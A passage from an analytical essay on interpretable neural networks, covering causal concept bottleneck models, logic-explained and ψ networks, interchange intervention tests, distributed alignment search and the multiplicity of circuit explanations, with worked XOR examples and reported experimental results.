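The experiments used two artificial datasets, the celebrity portraits in CelebA, and CIFAR-10. Averaged over all variables, the model's accuracy was between 0.1 and 1.9 points below that of a black box. The paper gives one point as an example of a competitive difference, and the gap was larger than that on three of the four datasets. But the model made better use of corrections than ordinary bottleneck models did. On CelebA, seven ground-truth interventions raised its accuracy on the remaining variables by about 15 points, while ordinary bottleneck models made a similar gain only after people had corrected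 every concept.

Dominici and colleagues also tested what they call blocking. If A affects B only through C, fixing C should remove A's effect on B. They measured how much of the effect remained:

| Model | CelebA | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 97.8% | 100% |
| Concept embeddings | 106% | 100% |
| Causal concept graph | 0% | 0% |

These numbers follow almost entirely from the models' designs. In the graph model, fixing C cuts the only path from A to B, so the result must be zero. In the other two models, every concept connects directly to the answer, and fixing C leaves those connections intact. The test confirms that the software works as its designers intended, and users get a guarantee they can check on the graph. But the guarantee covers only the named variable A. The photograph still influences B through the unnamed numbers, which may contain the same information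 as A.

The published CelebA examples also show that the arrows need careful reading. In one, the model predicts "wearing lipstick" from "attractive", so by the model's own rules, adding lipstick can't change whether someone counts as attractive, because intervening on a variable doesn't alter its causes. Yet in the paper's table of counterfactuals, adding lipstick changes "not attractive" to "attractive". The two examples may come from separately trained models with different arrows. If so, a user has to check the graph of the exact model she is using, just as she has to check that model's extracted formulas.

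Dominici and colleagues don't claim that the arrows in their learned graph are true of the world. They say the graph is suited to verifying and controlling the model, not to studying how the data came about. That limit is sensible, and it means their model can answer the examiner's question but not the family's.

### Arrows that are meant to be true

De Felice and colleagues want the model's structure to match the real causal mechanisms, a property they call causal reliability. To build the causal graph, a standard algorithm first finds links in the data, leaving a link undirected where the data can't settle its direction. A language model with access to relevant documents then chooses a direction or deletes the link. It answers each query ten times, and the pipeline keeps the most frequent answer. The concept model calculates each variable as a weighted sum of its causes.

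De Felice and colleagues tested the graphs on data they generated from published networks whose true links are known. The table gives the number of wrong links.

| Network (true links) | Ordinary bottleneck | Data only | Data and language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia, lung disease (8) | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Sachs, cell signalling (17) | 23 | 17 | 7 |
| Insurance (52) | 74 | 19 | 18 |
| Alarm, patient monitoring (46) | 78 | 13 | 10 |
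| Hailfinder, weather (66) | 117 | 22 | 22 |

All the graphs are much better than the ordinary bottleneck's structure, but that is a low standard. The language model helped a lot on the two smallest networks and hardly at all on Insurance and Hailfinder. The networks are textbook examples published between 1988 and 2005, so its training data may have included the right answers. That would not help a hospital with a new question. With 22 wrong links in a network of 66, a reader can't safely base a treatment on any single arrow.

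Accuracy on the final task was close to that of a black-box model, for instance 74.7% against 75.0% on CelebA and 58.1% against 60.3% on a modified set of bird photographs.

In another experiment, all the odd digits were green in the training images, and all the even digits were green in the test images. The data-driven step linked colour to oddness, and the language model correctly removed that link from the graph. The trained model still failed on the test images, as did all the others, because its encoder had learned to use colour. It reached about 90% accuracy only after people entered the true digit, which already determines whether the digit is odd. This result shows that the graph kept colour out of the last step, but it doesn't show that the model had become robust.

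The fairness test used CelebA portraits and an invented hiring rule, in which attractive people count as qualified and qualified people with a pointy nose should get the job. De Felice and colleagues held "qualified" fixed and measured how much "attractive" still affected the decision. The effect fell to 0.0%, while in the ordinary bottleneck models it remained at 11.8% or rose to 21.9%. As with blocking, the zero follows from the graph. A separate network also computes the weights in each sum from the photograph, so an applicant's looks could still influence the decision without passing through the concept "attractive", and the test would not detect it.

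De Felice and colleagues say they don't claim to identify the true causal equations, and they leave hidden common causes, like the shallow water in the ponds, to future work. Such causes would matter a great deal in hospital records, where doctors' decisions depend on many things that nobody writes down.

### Writing known causes into the rules

If experts already know the causes, engineers could supply them as rules, but the penalty in semantic-based regularisation doesn't preserve the causal direction. A doctor who knows that smoking damages the lungs might write smoker(x) → damaged(x). In the product's clause form, the rule "if the lungs are undamaged, the patient doesn't smoke" has the same penalty. As with cats and animals, training may reduce the penalty by changing either score. Nothing in the objective identifies smoking as the cause, so the network learns at most that smoking and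 lung damage are associated.

To preserve the direction of causation, engineers have to restrict which variables the model may use to calculate which others. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) describes a model that allows this and uses logical rules to predict some concepts (children) from others (their parents). During training, a person can forbid one concept from being a parent of another, or require that a concept have no parents. Correcting a parent can then change which rule the model selects for a child and whether that rule evaluates to true. If "smoker" is a parent of "damaged lungs", intervening on "smoker" changes the prediction for "damaged lungs", but intervening on "damaged lungs" doesn't change "smoker".

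This is the most promising way to combine rules with causal knowledge, and it respects the principle that causal conclusions need causal assumptions. The doctor supplies the causal direction, so the rule is as reliable as she is. The approach suits some subjects less well because their features rarely cause one another. In CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, a brown crown doesn't cause grey legs. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* lists both causal concept graphs and De Felice and colleagues' model as not applicable to CUB. De Felice and colleagues had to choose a subset of CUB's concepts and define new ones to obtain deeper causal relations.

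How much an expert must supply depends on the question. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) requires complete equations for an exact counterfactual answer. If the equations are only partly specified, the framework can give a range for the answer, and only if the model is simple enough. With less information, it can calculate the effects of interventions, but not what would have happened in a particular case. According to the paper, there is also no automated way to verify that the causal model is right. For the stroke patients, a doctor would have to state how atrial fibrillation, its treatment and the admission policy affect one another, and other doctors would have to check this account against trials and medical knowledge that the formula doesn't contain.

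## Why a logical rule is not a mechanistic explanation

Suppose the examiner has run the hospital's task predictor on enough combinations of concepts to be sure the formula is right. She then knows how the answer depends on each concept, but not how the network gets from the concepts to the answer. Philosophers of science would say she has a correct causal claim without the mechanism behind it.

### What counts as a mechanism

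The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition that many philosophers now accept. A mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for the phenomenon. In the greenhouse effect, for example, the parts include the sun, the Earth and certain gases, and the activities include the Earth giving off infrared radiation and the gases absorbing it. The mechanism also includes how the parts are arranged. Facchini and Termine use a similar definition by Phyllis Illari and Jon Williamson, who speak of entities and activities instead of parts.

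Facchini and Termine also summarise two accounts of how scientists find mechanisms. According to William Bechtel and Robert Richardson, scientists break the phenomenon down into simpler activities (decomposition) and then work out which component carries out each one (localisation). Carl Craver and Lindley Darden describe a slower process that starts with a sketch full of black boxes, which scientists fill in as they learn more.

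A mechanistic explanation of a neural network would have to identify the steps between input and answer, the neurons or groups of neurons that carry out each step, and how each step feeds the next. It needn't mention every weight. Philosophers call a model purely phenomenal if it gives only the inputs and outputs and leaves out the relevant causes inside. For example, "heating makes a balloon expand" is true, causal and useful, but it leaves out the mechanism, which is that the molecules inside move faster and hit the rubber harder. A formula extracted from a network's inputs and outputs likewise leaves out the steps that connect them.

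### Two networks, one truth table

A truth table fixes an output for every combination of inputs, but many internal organisations can produce the same table. For example, two networks can compute XOR in different ways, even if every unit in both outputs 1 when its weighted sum is above a threshold and 0 otherwise.

- In network 1, one hidden unit detects "only a" (a − b > 0.5) and the other "only b" (b − a > 0.5). The output unit answers "yes" if either is on.
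- In network 2, one hidden unit detects "at least one" (a + b > 0.5) and the other "both" (a + b > 1.5). The output unit answers "yes" if "at least one" is on and "both" is off.

| a, b | Network 1: "only a" | Network 1: "only b" | Network 2: "at least one" | Network 2: "both" | Answer of either network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
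| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |

Deleting the "only b" unit makes network 1 get (0, 1) wrong, and deleting the "both" unit makes network 2 get (1, 1) wrong. An engineer could predict these errors from the mechanisms, but not from the truth table.

Most logic explained networks build their formula from inputs and final outputs only, so the procedure would extract the same formula from both:

(a AND NOT b) OR (NOT a AND b)

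This formula looks like network 1 only because disjunctive normal form always produces an OR of ANDs. The equivalent formula "(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)" looks like network 2, so the shape of a formula is no evidence of how the network is organised. The network may not even use logic gates. A network with hidden units max(0, a + b) and max(0, a + b − 1) can also compute XOR by subtracting twice the second unit from the first, and its first unit counts how many inputs are on.

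### Swapping values between inputs

To find out which formula describes the inside of a network, we have to change something inside it. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes the internal causes of a more complicated system. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes its main test, the interchange intervention, in which we transplant a value that the network computed for one input into its processing of another. For a logical formula, the test works like this:

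1. Write the formula as steps, such as u = a AND NOT b, v = b AND NOT a, answer = u OR v.
2. Guess which part of the network carries each intermediate value, for example that the first hidden unit carries u.
3. Run the network on one input, the source, and record the value of that part.
4. Run the network on another input, the base, but replace the value of that part with the recorded one. Let the rest of the network compute as usual.
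5. Make the same swap in the formula and compare the two answers.
6. Repeat this for many pairs of inputs. The share of swaps on which the answers agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

Network 1 passes every time. For network 2, take (0, 1) as the base and (0, 0) as the source. In the formula, u is 0 for both inputs, so the swap changes nothing and the answer should stay "yes". But in network 2, the swap changes the first hidden unit from 1 to 0, and the answer switches to "no". Under this guess, the steps above are therefore wrong as a description of network 2, although they give the right answer for every ordinary input.

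A failed test can also mean that we looked in the wrong place. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give the example of a network that computes "a AND b" without error. Its hidden neurons are

h1 = 0.94a − 0.34b and h2 = 0.34a + 0.94b,

and it answers "yes" if their sum is above 1.8. Suppose we guess that h1 carries a. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, the swap should turn the answer into "yes". It raises h1 from −0.34 to 0.60, but the sum is then only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer is still "no". The guess fails because each neuron carries a mixture of a and b. If we treat the two values as a point on a plane and rotate it by 20 degrees, one coordinate becomes exactly a and the other exactly b. Swapping the rotated coordinate and then rotating back gives the right answer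 every time.

Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search, finds such rotations by gradient descent. They trained a network to judge whether two pairs of items matched, meaning that the items were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. They found parts of the network that carried "the first pair is equal" and "the second pair is equal", with an interchange accuracy of 100%. Part of a language model also scored 100% for representing whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", but closer analysis showed that it just stored the two words separately. Even a perfect score can therefore leave some doubt about what a part represents.

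### Too many explanations can pass

The search for the right part can also be too flexible. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, we can match any network to any algorithm if we allow any reversible transformation instead of just rotations. They also reached 100% interchange accuracy on language models with random weights, using the task of completing a sentence with the right person's name. These models can't do the task, so the success came from the transformation. Limiting the search to rotations avoids this problem, but it assumes that networks store information in a way that rotations can separate.

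Even in a very small network, a search for mechanistic explanations can find many that fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. It was small enough for them to examine every circuit, meaning a subset of its neurons and connections that links inputs to output. They tested each circuit by deleting everything outside it, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they found an average of about 536 ways to assign every neuron a logic gate that fitted its activity, or 45,543 altogether.

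They also worked in the other direction, starting from a formula and looking for neurons that passed the interchange test. XOR has 56 different formulas at the depth they allowed. They tried only two of them on this network and found 159 perfect matches. Both formulas fitted the network, and the same formula fitted in several places.

Larger networks made the problem worse. When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five and trained networks on various logic gates, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from formulas. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

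This affects mechanistic claims as much as logical rules. A researcher who finds a circuit that reproduces a behaviour, and logic gates that fit the circuit, may have found one of thousands of equally good descriptions. The counts probably overstate the disagreement, though, because adding a harmless connection to a working circuit produces another working circuit. The networks also had far more capacity than XOR needs, and the number of explanations fell as each network had to learn more gates at once, up to about four. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may behave differently, but point out that someone would have to show why. In their experiments, preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

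### A formula for every neuron

Among logic explained networks, the ψ network has the strongest claim to a mechanistic explanation, because each of its neurons has its own formula. Ciravegna and colleagues describe a ψ network for XOR in which one hidden neuron has the formula "NOT c1 AND c2", another has "c1 AND NOT c2", and the output neuron joins them with OR. This looks like decomposition and localisation, since it assigns each logical step to a particular neuron. The procedure would also give networks 1 and 2 different neuron formulas, and the difference disappears only when it substitutes these formulas into one another and simplifies the result.

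The low fidelity of ψ networks suggests that these formulas may not describe real working parts, but it is a measure of the whole chain of formulas. If each of ten neurons followed its own formula on 95% of inputs, independently of the others, all ten would do so together on only about 60%. Most of the individual formulas could therefore be fairly accurate even though the final one is poor.

High fidelity wouldn't settle the question either. In the earlier example of a ψ network, neuron p had the formula "A AND NOT B", neuron q had "A OR C", and the output was "p OR NOT q". These weights for the output neuron reproduce the values given there:

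output = sigmoid(6.4p − 10q + 5)

With these weights, the formula agrees with the network on all eight combinations of A, B and C, so its fidelity is 100%. In the base input (0, 0, 1), p is 0.3, q is 0.8 and the answer is "no". In the source input (1, 0, 0), q is 0.6. Both values of q round to 1, so according to the formula, replacing the base's q with the source's should change nothing. But the replacement raises the sum inside the sigmoid from −1.08 to 0.92 and the output from 0.25 to 0.72, which changes the answer to "yes".

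No ordinary input could have revealed this, because p is 0.3 only when A is 0 and q is 0.6 only when A is 1. Over all pairs of inputs, the interchange accuracy for each hidden neuron is 60 out of 64, or about 94%. The neurons in this example are therefore close to being logic gates, but they also pass on graded values that the formulas ignore.

The same test would settle the question for a real ψ network. The engineers could swap the value of one hidden neuron at a time between pairs of patients or photographs, and report the interchange accuracy for each neuron. They should repeat the test with randomly chosen formulas, because almost any formula scores well when the swap rarely affects the answer. Sutter and colleagues' objection wouldn't apply, because each formula already belongs to a particular neuron, so there is no transformation to search for.

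Until someone does this, the neuron formulas are hypotheses about how the network's parts work. Ciravegna and colleagues call the ψ network "fully interpretable" and rate its interpretability "very high", but they rate the quality of its explanations "low". The high interpretability rating seems to reflect that every neuron has a formula, which doesn't guarantee that the formula is true of the neuron.

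### The concept encoder

Even if every neuron in the task predictor passed the test, the explanation of an image classifier would begin only after the concept encoder, g, had done most of the work. When Ciravegna and colleagues write a rule about photographs instead of concepts, g appears in it as a symbol:

∀x (y(g(x)) ↔ φ(g(x)))

Here y is the class and φ is the extracted formula. The rule applies to every photograph x, but it doesn't describe what g does. In Craver and Darden's terms, the rule is a sketch, and g is its largest black box. For bird photographs and handwritten digits, g is a convolutional network, which detects small patterns in an image and combines them over many layers. None of the designs extracts a formula for those layers.

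Whether an explanation with such a gap can still be mechanistic depends on the definition. *Mechanistic?* (2024), which traces how neural network research uses the word, gives a technical definition that covers causal mechanisms for all or part of the path from input to output. The neuron formulas of a ψ network could meet this definition if they passed the swap test. Some researchers want a complete causal pathway from the model's inputs to its outputs, which would rule out any formula that starts from the encoder's scores.

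The hospital network has no such gap. Its inputs are already named features, so the task predictor is the entire model. A ψ network trained on those records could in principle have a complete mechanistic explanation, but its formulas had their lowest fidelity on this task.

### What happens when a named unit does nothing

Nobody seems to have published interchange interventions on a logic explained network or a network trained with semantic-based regularisation. The closest experiment is in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026). The networks received images of three coloured digits. One digit pointed to one of the other two, and the right answer was "yes" if the digit it pointed to was 5 or more. Each digit had its own encoder, which ended in a single unit, much like a concept score.

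In three of the 18 networks, Khanzadeh and colleagues added a second encoder for the pointer and made the rest of the network use it instead. The original unit still matched the second encoder on every image from the usual collection, where large digits were red and small ones green. The networks also made no errors on new images of the same kind. But setting the original unit to a different value did not change their answers. A formula that included this unit could have matched these networks perfectly on such images, although the unit played no part in the answer.

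Their auditing procedure also missed the problem at first, because it chose only interventions on which its candidate explanations disagreed, and all the candidates assumed that the network used the unit. When the audit covered larger changes, 97% of its certificates for these networks were void. Twenty random interventions exposed 69% of those. Engineers who test a formula should therefore include some random swaps as well as the ones they choose based on their hypothesis.

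Semantic-based regularisation needs a different version of the test. If a network has separate outputs for "webbed feet" and "waterbird", and neither feeds into the other, changing the first can't affect the second. The rule can be part of the mechanism only if the hidden layers connect the two. The engineers would have to find where those layers carry information about feet, copy that information from a run on a duck photograph into a run on a sparrow photograph, and see whether the "waterbird" score rises.

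They could also train for this directly. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) introduced interchange intervention training, which makes swaps during training and adjusts the network until its answers match those of a chosen algorithm after the same swaps. Semantic-based regularisation penalises outputs that break a rule, whereas this method penalises internal values that don't play their assigned role. It requires more work from the engineers because somebody has to specify the causal model by hand, as *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) points out.

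The difference also matters when a logic explained network imitates another model. *CAuSE* (2025) contrasts ordinary imitation, which copies a model's outputs, with interchange training, which also aligns the imitator's internal causes with the original's. Interchange training would make the network's formula much better evidence about the original model, but it requires access to the original's internal values, which a company that keeps its software secret won't provide.

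### When the rule is the better explanation

A defender of logical rules can reply that a mechanistic explanation is the wrong thing to ask for. If a warden wants to know why the classifier rejected a secretary bird, "it has a hooked bill and no webbed feet" answers her question. A description of the hidden units would be longer and less helpful to her. The two XOR networks support this reply. If someone asks why *both* output "no" for (1, 1), the best explanation is that both compute XOR. The "only a" unit can't explain it, since network 2 has no such unit.

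Philosophers who favour mechanisms mostly accept that an explanation need not describe one. *Explanation* (Bechtel and Abrahamsen, 2005) claims only that scientists often look for a mechanism when they want an explanation, particularly in the life sciences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, how complete an explanation has to be depends on its purpose, and a true generalisation can explain an event without any account of the mechanism. A logical rule resembles the general account of a program's functions that satisfied Facchini and Termine's biologist, and many people need nothing more detailed.

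Méloux and colleagues consider a similar reply to their own results, that perhaps we don't need to choose among several explanations if they all predict the network's behaviour and let people control it. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which make the same predictions from different starting points.

I think the reply succeeds for the warden, as long as the rule is accurate and its concepts mean what she thinks they mean. It fails for anyone who plans to change the network. An engineer who wants to delete hidden units to save memory, or retrain the network for a new reserve, needs to know which parts do what. So does a security expert working out how an attacker could exploit the graded values that a formula leaves out.

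### Circuits in large models

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability start from a network's internals, and much of their recent work concerns large language models, which have no short list of named inputs from which to build a truth table. In a well-known result from 2022, researchers identified a circuit in a language model that picks the right name to finish a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to". *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied causal abstraction to the language model Alpaca, and Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, credits distributed alignment search with making causal abstraction tests practical beyond small, controlled settings. *MIB* (2025) turned these tests into a benchmark for comparing methods.

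The tests are harder to apply to a language model than to a ψ network. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) explains that a single list of the model's activations probably carries more variables than it has numbers. Swapping the whole list is therefore likely to change other variables too, so researchers have to find the part that carries the variable they want to study.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that, by November 2026, researchers could identify neurons, features, circuits and larger patterns of activity associated with a model's behaviour. They think the main difficulty has shifted from observing these to inferring mechanisms from them, and they propose five principles for making such inferences more rigorous. They add that establishing what a model's mechanisms reveal about the world requires evidence from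 outside the model.

A circuit usually explains one behaviour of a large model, whereas a formula is meant to describe a whole class in a small model. The two could complement each other in the concept encoder. Researchers have found neurons in image networks that detect recognisable features, and compact circuits that connect those neurons. If the reserve's engineers traced the score for "hooked bill" back through the encoder in this way, they might learn whether it depends on the shape of the bill or on the blue sky behind the bird.
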